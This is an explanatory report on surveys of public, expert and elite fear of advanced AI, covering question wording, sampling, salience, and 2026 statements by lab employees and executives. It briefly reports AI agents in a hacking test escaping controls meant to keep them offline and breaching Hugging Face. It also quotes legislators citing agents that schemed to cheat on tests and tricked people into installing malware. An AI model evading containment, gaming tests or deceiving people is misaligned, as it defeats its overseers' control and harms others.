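# Public and elite anxiety about advanced AI, and what scarcity and perceived threat do to behaviour

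## What counts as fear of AI, and how it is measured

Fear of artificial intelligence (AI) covers several different worries. Some people expect software to take their jobs, some dislike the idea of a machine making decisions about their loans or medical treatment, and some think AI systems could escape human control and kill everybody. Pollsters have asked the public about all of these worries, mostly in the United States, and respondents often sound seriously concerned. Some of the people who build AI voice the same fears, and press reports say that a few of them, along with some of the very rich, are preparing for disaster. A common explanation for such behaviour is scarcity. People who feel short of what they need, or who think their survival is at stake, supposedly hoard, refuse to give way and fight back. Testing that explanation requires tracing whether people's beliefs about AI affect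 their feelings and then their behaviour, but most polls measure only beliefs.

### How AI fear became a polling subject

Pollsters were asking about AI well before ChatGPT. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski, 2020) describes an older scale that Liang and Lee built from the Chapman Survey of American Fears, a yearly poll by Chapman University. Its four items covered robots that make their own decisions, robots replacing workers, AI in general, and people trusting AI to do work. Roughly a quarter of Americans showed a heightened level of fear on this scale.

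The risk of extinction from AI became headline news in 2023. In March, Elon Musk and many others signed a letter asking for a pause in AI development. Two months later, hundreds of executives and academics signed a one-sentence statement (Los Angeles Times, *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology*, 2023). The signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023, from the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety). Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, put their number above 350. Within four days, the think tank Rethink Priorities was polling Americans about the statement, and most respondents agreed with it.

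The busiest stretch came in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later called the breach a "warning shot" (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents*). *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) lists what followed in September: the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the industry to pace itself. Meta's chief AI officer has also warned of a loss of control (Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*).

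At least four national polls appeared between mid-September and 8 October, soon after the September warnings, and Quinnipiac University opened its release by mentioning the recent warnings about rogue agents. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. That figure had hardly changed since March, before the attack, so the increase in polling is not evidence that fear had surged.

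### Estimate, threat, emotion and action

Those four polls asked about different things. Quinnipiac found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers a poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk of that outcome. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a poll about the speed of development, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that the public wants AI slowed but not stopped. These answers don't establish that Americans fear AI, because a person can be concerned about something, or want it slowed, without being afraid. They also don't show what respondents do about it.

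This section distinguishes four things. A *risk estimate* is a stated probability that a defined harm will happen by a given date. A *perceived threat* is a person's judgement that something could harm them or their group. An *emotion*, such as fear or anxiety, is something a person feels. An *action* is something a person does, such as saving money, stockpiling tinned food or joining a protest.

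Suppose a pollster surveys Ruth, a hypothetical respondent. She puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity by 2100 at 10%. She says she is "somewhat" concerned that AI could threaten human survival, because a one in ten chance is not negligible, but that she worries about AI "only a little" from day to day. She has bought no supplies, written to no politician and changed nothing about her pension. Pollsters who asked different questions could classify Ruth as alarmed or calm, even if they all recorded her answers correctly. She is not being irrational, since she may think that nothing she does would make a difference, or may never have thought about the number until she was asked.

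Many people see a substantial chance of extinction from AI but hardly worry about AI in their daily lives. Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,407 American adults in June 2023 and estimated that half the population would put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 15% or more. In the same survey, 68% worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives "only a little bit" at most. If both figures are right, at least 18% of adults must belong to both groups.

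The form of the question can change the estimate. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities offered respondents verbal categories and estimated that 66% of the population thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". In June it asked for a percentage instead and estimated that only 13% would say zero. The change in answer format probably explains the gap, since two months of news could hardly have produced one that large. Rethink Priorities also cautions that people who answer in percentages may not fully understand what the numbers imply.

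Perceived threat and fear are harder to distinguish, because everyday language often treats them as the same thing. Kieslich and colleagues measured them separately in 891 members of a German online panel, who were far better educated than the country as a whole. They asked people to rate how threatening they found AI programs that do particular things, on a scale from 1 to 5, and how strongly they felt afraid, frightened or anxious. The threat ratings depended heavily on what the program did. Software that detects diseases scored 1.8 on average, software that decides on the treatment 4.0, and software that decides whom to hire 4.4. Kieslich and colleagues hold that perceived threat is necessary for fear but not enough to produce it, since someone who sees a danger and expects to cope with it may stay calm. They also conclude that perceived threat triggers fear, but a single questionnaire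 can show only that the two are correlated.

Psychologists often use the phrase "AI anxiety" to mean worry about what AI may do to oneself or to society, and researchers usually measure it by asking people about their own feelings. The scales often have nothing to do with extinction. In *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025), school students rated statements such as feeling anxious about having to learn AI tools, on a scale from 1 to 7. Their average on the learning items was a mild 3.1, and the highest score, 4.5, was for the fear that AI would make people lazier. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) presents a prototype with 13 items, on competence, jobs, the stress of adapting, privacy and the possibility that AI tools become conscious. Its developers used responses simulated by language models and had not yet validated the scale on people in the usual way. A high score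 on either scale would be weak evidence that someone expects AI to end the world.

### The public, elites and experts

The public here means the adults of a country, usually the United States. Elites are people with unusual influence over AI or unusual means to protect themselves: officials, executives, leading researchers and the very rich. This definition deliberately includes people such as property billionaires, who may know no more about AI than the public does but can afford protection such as a bunker.

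"AI expert" has no settled meaning, so each survey has to define it. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* defines an expert as anyone living in the United States whose work or research relates to AI and who had presented or published at one of 21 conferences in 2023 and 2024. The conferences range from NeurIPS, a leading meeting for machine-learning research, to the AI in Finance Summit New York, so the experts might include both people who design neural networks and people who sell software to banks. Pew found email addresses for 7,933 people and got 1,013 completed surveys, about one in eight. Brian Kennedy, a senior researcher at Pew, says in its *Q&A* that the answers represent only those who gave them, because nobody knows the make-up of the whole field.

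The groups overlap, especially at the top. The signatories of the 2023 statement included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia. Paul Christiano fits nearly every description. According to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he helped invent a standard method for training chatbots, ran safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. So when elites and experts agree about a danger, it is partly because some people belong to both groups. Some of them also have products to sell, and the Los Angeles Times asked in a headline whether the extinction warning was a marketing ploy.

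### Samples and margins of error

The quality of a poll's sample depends on how people joined it. Pew Research Center (2023) defines a *probability-based panel* as one recruited at random from a list that covers most of the population, such as home addresses. In an *opt-in* sample, people volunteer, often after seeing an advert online, and usually for a small payment.

Random selection gives the margin of error its meaning. If a pollster could repeat a survey many times, about 95 of every 100 results would fall within the margin of the true figure. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* gives some answer, the margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and it is widest when *p* is one half. For Pew's 1,013 experts that comes to 3.1 percentage points, which is the figure Pew reports. For its 5,410 members of the public the formula gives 1.3 points, but Pew reports 1.6 because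 it counts some respondents more heavily than others to make the sample match the population, and this weighting reduces precision somewhat.

In April 2026 the Chapman survey interviewed 1,221 adults, and 51.9% were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm politics, according to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. That fear ranked third, and fear of AI harming the economy ranked seventh, with 49.7%. With a sample of that size, the order from third place to seventh could easily be due to sampling error.

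The margin of error also excludes errors that don't come from random sampling. Dominitz and Manski (2024) argue that pollsters should publish a total margin of error that includes them. Refusals are one source of such error. Pew's survey of the public had a 91% response rate among the panel members it contacted, but the rate falls to 3% after accounting for everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out. Weighting can correct for differences in age or education, but not for differences in attitudes to AI that demographic variables don't capture.

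Opt-in samples also include people who click through a questionnaire for the money. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* describes a test in which 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. In another opt-in poll, 20% of young adults agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew asked the same question in its own random panel, the figure was 3%. Careless "yes" answers distort results most when the true share is tiny. A few percentage points of error hardly matter to a finding that most people are uneasy about AI, but they could account for everyone who reports stocking a shelter against it.

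A plus-or-minus figure on an opt-in poll therefore deserves suspicion. *Margin of Sampling Error* (2023), from the American pollsters' association AAPOR, distinguishes the ordinary margin from the "credibility interval" that some opt-in pollsters publish, which rests on assumptions that may be hard to check. Rethink Priorities also used an opt-in sample, recruited through the paid survey site Prolific, but it removed people who failed attention checks and used a statistical model to adjust the answers to the make-up of the US population. These steps make its results useful, although no model can fully correct for the use of volunteers.

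### Means and medians

In surveys about extinction, averages cause as much trouble as samples. If ten people put the probability of extinction at 0, 1, 1, 1, 10, 20, 25, 40, 70 and 95 per cent, the most common answer is 1%. The *median*, the point with half the answers on either side, is 15%. The *mean*, the total divided by ten, is 26%. If the person who answered 95% changes to 50%, the mean drops to 22% but the median stays at 15%.

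The ten invented answers match what Rethink Priorities estimated for American adults in 2023. The most common answer was around 1%, the median was 15% and the mean was 26%. A journalist could truthfully write that the average American sees a one-in-four chance of extinction, or that the most common answer is one in a hundred. The median is the safer single number for describing the typical respondent, while the mean is higher because some people give very high answers. Rethink Priorities recommends showing the whole distribution.

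### The question about scarcity

A *scarcity mindset* is the feeling of having less than one needs, and some psychologists say that it narrows attention to the shortage. For AI, the question is whether people who feel short of resources, or who see their survival at stake, hoard, prepare or resist. Hoarding might mean precautionary saving, which is putting more money aside because future income has become less certain. Preparing, or prepping, means storing supplies or building shelter in case normal life breaks down. Resisting could range from voting to blockading a building site.

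Feeling short of money now is different from fearing a loss later. A cashier who is behind on her rent lacks money now, while a well-paid programmer who expects AI to do her job within three years and a billionaire with a bunker do not. If scarcity does narrow attention, the cashier will focus on the rent and may have less attention left for AI than the other two. She also has no money left to save or spend on supplies. The programmer may well save more, but ordinary prudence about future income would lead her to do that even without a scarcity mindset.

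## What the public fears, and how much it matters to them

### Worry about AI in daily life

Every year since 2021, Pew has asked American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, jumped to 52% in 2023, and has hardly changed since. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports 52% again, from a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. Pew recruits its panel at random, so this is probably the most trustworthy trend available.

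Nearly all of the rise came in one step, around the time ChatGPT made chatbots familiar. The national figure then stayed level for three years while AI systems improved a great deal, so people's answers can't depend only on how capable the systems are.

The flat total also conceals opposite shifts among different groups. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, the first majority in that age group. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%. The parties also swapped places. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports that concern rose from 46% to 56% among Democrats over the same three years and fell from 59% to 49% among Republicans. Most of that change came from liberal Democrats, who rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, who fell by 14 points. Events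 in AI were the same for both groups, so events alone don't explain the opposite shifts. People may be taking cues from politicians on their own side, now that candidates argue about data centres and regulation, but Pew did not test that.

Pew's question measures which feeling is stronger, not how strong either one is. Someone who is mildly uneasy and not at all excited counts as more concerned than excited, but someone who is equally terrified and thrilled does not. Quinnipiac asks about concern and excitement separately. Its March 2026 telephone poll of 1,397 adults found that 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI, though only 38% were very concerned (Quinnipiac University Poll). It also found that 35% were excited, so at least 15% must have been both.

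Quinnipiac also found a change that Pew's trend doesn't show. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The share expecting more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%, while the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Many of the undecided seem to have decided that AI will do more harm than good. The pollsters' results may differ because Pew offers a middle answer, which 37% chose in 2026, and people can become somewhat gloomier about AI and still choose it.

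Americans are more likely to say they are cautious or concerned about advances in AI than scared. In the spring, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 Americans to pick from a list all the words that described their feelings about these advances. "Cautious" came first with 54%, followed by "concerned" with 47%. "Scared" and "hopeful" each got 23%.

### The end of the human race

YouGov, which polls an opt-in panel, has asked since April 2023 how concerned people are, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In the first survey, of 20,810 adults, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, or 46% altogether (YouGov (2023)). The combined share was 43% that November, in a sample of 1,989 (YouGov (2023)). It fell to 36% in late 2024, in a survey of 1,110 adults reported by MarketingProfs, a marketing publication. YouGov (2025) found 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June.

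The fall from 2023 to late 2024 is too large to be sampling error alone. The rise in 2025 is less certain. YouGov gives its June poll a margin of error of about 4 points. If the March poll had a similar margin, the two results would have to differ by about 5.7 points (4 × √2) before chance became an unlikely explanation, and they differ by six. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on society also rose, from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, so opinion probably did become more negative, but the exact size of the change is uncertain.

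In the newest poll, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61% of liberals are concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives has gone from 45% to 44%. If liberals are roughly a quarter of adults, their 19-point rise would by itself add about five points to the national figure. The total would then be slightly above its 2023 level, unless moderates have become less concerned.

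In a survey that ran from 18 February to 1 March 2026, YouGov found 41% concerned that "a technology" will cause the end of the human race. This figure doesn't belong in the series because the question wasn't specifically about AI. Anyone who worries that AI will end the human race should also worry that a technology will, so the broader question should produce a higher figure, but it produced a slightly lower one than the June 2025 question about AI. Public mood could have changed between the two surveys, but there is evidence from 2023 that naming a particular cause raises the numbers.

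People who worry about AI causing extinction are not always the people who worry about AI in daily life, so a single measure of "AI fear" would miss the difference. In an April 2023 YouGov survey, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. In Pew's survey that year, older adults were more worried, with 61% more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 42% of young adults.

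### How wording changes the answer

Critics complained that the first YouGov poll used leading questions, because it had already asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence and had mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". A few days later, YouGov polled 1,000 new respondents. It dropped the question about intelligence, moved the one about a pause in AI research to the end, listed AI beside eight other possible causes of extinction, and let people answer that AI could not possibly end the human race, which one in ten did. The share who were concerned was again 46%, so the complaint seems to have been wrong, at least for this result.

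In the same poll, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race when asked before any cause was mentioned. Later, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. This makes little sense if the answers are considered judgements, because anyone who fears that nuclear weapons will end humanity must also fear that humanity will end. YouGov attributed the gap to the conjunction fallacy, the habit of judging a detailed story more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. A simpler possibility is that many people had not thought about nuclear war until they were asked about it.

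The same pattern appears, to a smaller degree, in worries about jobs. In March 2026 Blue Rose Research, an American firm that also measures how much campaign videos raise support for Democrats, asked 6,594 people about their worries for the year ahead. Its *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* reports that 52% were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job, and 56% were concerned that this would happen because of AI.

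Survey questions about concern and likelihood can measure different things even when their totals are similar. In April 2023, 46% of respondents were concerned about AI wiping out humanity and 44% thought it at least somewhat likely. For an act of God, 42% were concerned and 62% thought it at least somewhat likely, presumably because some believers expect the world to end that way and are at peace with it. The word "concerned" also leaves people to decide whether to report how bad the outcome would be or how worried they are after allowing for its improbability.

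Far fewer people name AI when they have to choose between dangers. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adults to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. Only 16% picked robots or AI, compared with 55% for nuclear war and 34% for climate change. Two months earlier, 43% were concerned about AI ending the human race. Both figures can be right, because a person may worry about AI and still think three other causes are more likely.

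Politico, an American news outlet, polled 2,064 people in mid-September 2026 and reported that 63% say AI could destroy humanity "one day", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. The vague time frame probably raises that figure. *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество*, by the Russian news agency Interfax, gives the separate answers. Of those polled, 17% thought the destruction of humanity almost certain, 20% saw a serious risk and 26% a moderate one. Without the "moderate" answers, the total is 37%. By contrast, when the American magazine The Argument polled voters in May and June, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

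| Date | What pollsters asked Americans | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% | YouGov |
| April 2023 | At least somewhat likely that AI will do so | 44% | YouGov |
| June 2025 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 43% | YouGov |
| August 2025 | AI among up to three likeliest causes of extinction | 16% | YouGov |
| May–June 2026 | Likely that humanity goes extinct because of AI | 27% | Jain |
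| September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% | Interfax |
| September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |

Some of the spread among the 2026 polls may reflect a real change in opinion, because the attack on Hugging Face and the warnings from AI researchers came between the June poll and the September ones. But the June 2025 figure was more than double the August one, and nothing comparable happened in between, so most of that gap must come from the wording of the questions.

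### Britain and other countries

The pollster Opinium surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over in the United Kingdom in April for King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026). 41% agreed that they were afraid of AI, and 48% would rather avoid technologies based on it. Only 24% thought AI was positive for humanity, while 39% disagreed. Even so, 43% expected to use AI in the future, and 26% did not.

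The 41% of Britons who are afraid and the 23% of Americans who are scared aren't comparable, because the Americans had to pick the word from a list, while the British only had to agree with a statement, which takes less conviction. The two countries look more alike on jobs. In Britain, 57% think AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates and cause widespread unemployment. In the United States, 71% expect fewer jobs over the next 20 years, a milder claim that is easier to accept.

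British university students are much more positive about AI than the general public, with 43% calling it good for humanity. But they are also more likely to expect it to destroy jobs so fast that it causes civil unrest (34%, against 22% of the public).

There is little evidence from other countries. Politico's September survey also reached Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain, with 12,407 respondents in the six countries. The Russian news article *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* (72news.ru) presents these figures as the shares who see a danger in uncontrolled AI: 50.8% in Britain, 50.2% in Canada, 48.3% in France, 47.7% in the United States and 45.1% in Germany. That is probably a mistake, because the American figure matches the 48% who, according to Interfax, want to suspend further development, and is well below the 63% who see at least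 a moderate risk. If the figures do describe support for a pause, that support is similar across the five countries, but they don't show whether people there are equally afraid.

### Where AI ranks among other concerns

Most of the questions above measure how bad people think AI is. AI scores far lower on *salience*, which is how high an issue ranks among a person's concerns.

The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. While 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain, the magazine's director of political data, reports that a quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not name AI as one of their top two issues.

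If 27% of voters think AI is likely to wipe out humanity, and 25% think so without putting AI in their top two issues, then about 2% think so and also put AI in their top two. That is roughly 7% of the voters who expect extinction. The other 4% who put AI in their top two come from the 73% of voters who don't think extinction likely, a rate of between 5% and 6%. Both rates are approximate because of rounding, but they differ so little that expecting extinction seems to make a voter hardly any more likely to treat AI as a leading issue. About two-thirds of the voters who put AI in their top two don't think extinction likely, so they must have had other reasons.

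The article's headline says that these voters "don't care", but the poll doesn't show that. Each voter could pick only two issues, and someone who picked prices and health care may still care a good deal about AI. However, AI also ranks low on a longer list. Blue Rose Research places it 29th of 39 issues, although it gained more importance over the previous year than any other. The dated surveys in the same presentation run from December 2025 to March 2026, so the ranking almost certainly predates the summer's incidents.

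### Why a grave danger can rank so low

One explanation, which has some merit, is that people don't really believe what they tell pollsters. In April 2023 a quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end the human race, and one in ten were concerned about all nine of the causes on YouGov's list. Some of them may really worry about aliens, but many were probably just willing to call themselves somewhat concerned about anything that terrible. I suspect the poll can't show whether this was true of most of them.

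The August 2025 question made people choose, so it gives a rough check on how firm such answers are. Aliens dropped to 2%. Nuclear war, at 55%, stayed close to the 66% who were concerned about nuclear weapons in 2023, while AI fell from 46% to 16%. The comparison is crude because the surveys are two years apart and their questions differ, but it suggests that concern about AI is shallow in many people and firm in a sizeable minority.

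Carelessness alone also wouldn't explain why concern about extinction rose by 19 points among liberals and not at all among conservatives, because careless answers wouldn't vary with ideology. Respondents might still be insincere in another way, by giving the answer they think suits their side.

A second explanation is that people mean what they say but see no way to act on it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 67% of Americans have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. A Quinnipiac University poll in September found that 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A voter who trusts neither might reasonably vote on an issue where she thinks her vote could make a difference.

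But distrust could just as well push an issue up the list, as it does when voters get angry about corruption. People also know what remedy they want. In the spring, 75% told YouGov that they wanted AI more regulated, and in September 86% told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. But they may not expect to get these rules. To test that, a pollster would have to check whether people who fear extinction rank AI higher when they have more faith in the government, and the published results don't break the answers down that way.

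British parents offer a partial test, because they have ways to act on their worry. Half of those with children under 30 are worried about what AI will do to their child's career, according to King's College London. Among parents of children aged 11 to 29, 31% have talked with their child about it and 29% have encouraged a career that they think AI is less likely to affect. If parents in this narrower group are just as likely to be worried, and everyone who talked with their child was worried, then nearly four in ten worried parents haven't talked with their child about it. The share would be higher if some of the parents who talked weren't worried. A lack of options can't fully explain this, because these parents could talk to their children.

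Jain's own explanation is distance, meaning that voters can imagine terrible outcomes but the danger stays theoretical until they see it in their own lives. This fits several results that the other two explanations don't cover. In the spring YouGov survey, 61% thought AI would affect society a lot, but only 19% thought it would affect their own lives a lot. Similarly, 46% thought negative effects on society were likely, and 28% thought the same of negative effects on their own lives. Gottfried and colleagues found a smaller gap in the same direction, 40% against 31%. Workers are also much more likely to predict that jobs in general will disappear than that their own will.

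People also have more immediate worries. In December 2025, 61% of the people Blue Rose Research surveyed said that life had become less affordable over the past year, and only 51% said they could usually buy groceries without worrying much about the cost. Someone who worries about groceries every week can believe AI is dangerous and still rank that danger 29th.

Distance therefore seems the best single explanation, though shallow survey answers also seem to play a part. Jain compares AI to abortion, where polls gave little sign of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights across the United States, would hurt Republicans until it happened. If he is right, AI should climb the rankings once the danger looks real. The events of July and September 2026 were a first test of this.

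The results so far are mixed. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports on a poll from 18 to 21 September in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Worry also increased in Britain after that month's warnings, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, but Quinnipiac's figure for harm in daily life did not rise. Quinnipiac also asked people in September which worried them more, and 52% chose humans using AI to do harm while 33% chose AI agents acting on their own, although an attack by such agents had been in the news for weeks. None of these questions required people to rank AI against other concerns, such as the price of groceries, so a voter who calls the risk very serious may still leave it out of her top two.

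## What officials, executives and AI researchers fear

Officials, executives and researchers have a say in how companies build AI, unlike most people who worry about it, so their fears could affect its development much sooner than voters' fears could. These groups don't all fear the same things, and some are less worried than the public.

### AI researchers compared with the public

Pew Research Center asked many of the same questions of 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October that year. The experts were more than three times as likely as the public to expect AI to be good for the country.

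| View | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
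| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over AI in their own lives | 57% | 55% |
| Worry more about too little regulation than too much | 56% | about 60% |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

Experts and the public disagree about whether AI will do good overall and how it will affect work, but they are about equally worried about misinformation, bias and lax regulation. Experts are not always more optimistic about jobs, either. About three-quarters of each group expect fewer cashiers, and 62% of experts expect fewer truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public.

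Experts may be more positive because they understand the technology better, but they also disagree with each other, so knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at companies. People who dislike AI are also less likely to make a career of it, which may be another reason experts are more positive.

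The overall figure of 56% is partly a result of how many of the experts were men, which must have been about three-quarters (0.74 × 63 + 0.26 × 36 ≈ 56). With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%, still nearly three times the public's figure.

None of these answers rules out a fear of extinction, since an expert can expect AI to do good over 20 years and still see some chance that it kills everyone. The survey predates the events of 2026 and covered the whole field, so it isn't a good guide to how people feel at the few companies that build the most capable systems.

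### Local officials and state legislators

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and 504 in 2023, after it. Many of the harms these officials expected come from people misusing AI. For 2025–2050, 83% expected more surveillance, 69% more misinformation and 59% more political polarisation. In their own communities, 48% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 17% expected an increase.

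The officials became much gloomier about AI in a year. In 2022, 37% expected its overall effect up to 2100 to be positive and 35% expected it to be negative. In 2023, 22% expected a positive effect and 55% a negative one. With about 500 people in each survey, sampling error could explain a change of roughly six points, but not the 20-point rise in negative views. Support for government regulation rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. ChatGPT is the obvious explanation, although Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other influences.

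Democratic and Republican officials expected similar effects from AI, but Democrats were consistently more willing to support policies to deal with them. Although nearly half of the officials expected AI to lead to job losses in their community, 58% rejected a universal basic income (a regular payment to everybody), while 24% favoured it. Most officials (57%) thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% felt too poorly informed to make them.

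Those surveys are more than three years old, and local officials have little power over AI companies, though state legislators have more. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), issued on 3 September by the lead sponsors of laws on frontier AI (the most capable systems), called the recent behaviour of AI agents alarming. It cited agents that schemed to cheat on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. These legislators fear the AI systems themselves, whereas the local officials mostly worried about AI's effects on politics, privacy and work. But legislators who sponsor AI safety laws are probably more worried about AI than their colleagues, so their statement isn't evidence that officials in general have changed their minds.

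### Chief executives

In the best-known survey of business leaders on this question, taken at the Yale CEO Summit in June 2023, 42% of chief executives said AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. The 119 respondents included the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola. Egan's *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity* reports that 34% said it could happen in ten years, 8% said five, and 58% said it could never happen and they were "not worried".

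The 42% amounts to about 50 people. If Yale had picked the respondents at random, the margin of error would be about nine points, but Fortune (2023) describes the summit as invitation-only, so they may not have been typical of executives. The three answers add up to 100%, so there seems to have been no option for someone who thought AI might destroy humanity in 2050. An executive could also see the "potential" for disaster and still think it very improbable.

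In a separate question, 58% said the potential catastrophe of AI was not overstated. Since 58% had also said that AI could never destroy humanity, at least 16% must have given both answers. They may have had a smaller catastrophe in mind, or not thought much about either question. The poll is weak evidence of what executives feared in 2023 and can't show what they fear now.

### The staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier"

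On 28 July 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". A GitHub user's copy of the signatory list, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), shows 1,134 people that day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) gives the same total and mentions signatories from smaller laboratories, such as Thinking Machines.

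The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI down, in case that becomes necessary. They did not ask any company to slow down now, as Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They were particularly concerned that AI systems might begin to design their own successors faster than anyone could understand or control. But they begin their letter, which thezvi reprints in full and endorses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by saying that AI could help create "a dramatically better future".

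Senior figures signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Seventy signatories commented publicly, and they disagreed about how dangerous the situation was. David Clyde, who works on training models at OpenAI, wrote that he felt "quite afraid" of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer, a researcher at Google, thought a careless attempt to slow AI down could do more harm than good and signed so that any attempt would be well planned. The signatories supported having the option to slow down, but their signatures don't measure how frightened they were.

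It is even harder to tell what the other employees think. Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 employees and 500 of them sign. If all 500 meant it, the share of staff who agree with the statement could be anywhere from 25% to 100%. Some of the other 1,500 may think the danger is exaggerated, while others may not have seen the statement or may have thought it too weak to sign.

Comparing companies doesn't solve the problem, because although Anthropic had nearly three times as many signatories as Google, the numbers depend on how many people each company employs, how many of them work on AI and how widely colleagues shared the statement. Almost a quarter of the signatories (267) withheld their names, perhaps because they thought going public could harm them. Other supporters may not have signed for the same reason. An anonymous survey of randomly chosen laboratory staff would be much better evidence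 of what they believe.

### What the heads of the companies said in September

On 12 September, Amodei went further than the letter. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote, as quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*. He proposed three steps:

- AI companies should bring in outside evaluators to check that their work is proceeding responsibly.
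- Companies in democratic countries should agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments should work with authoritarian ones, as far as possible, to make the effort global.

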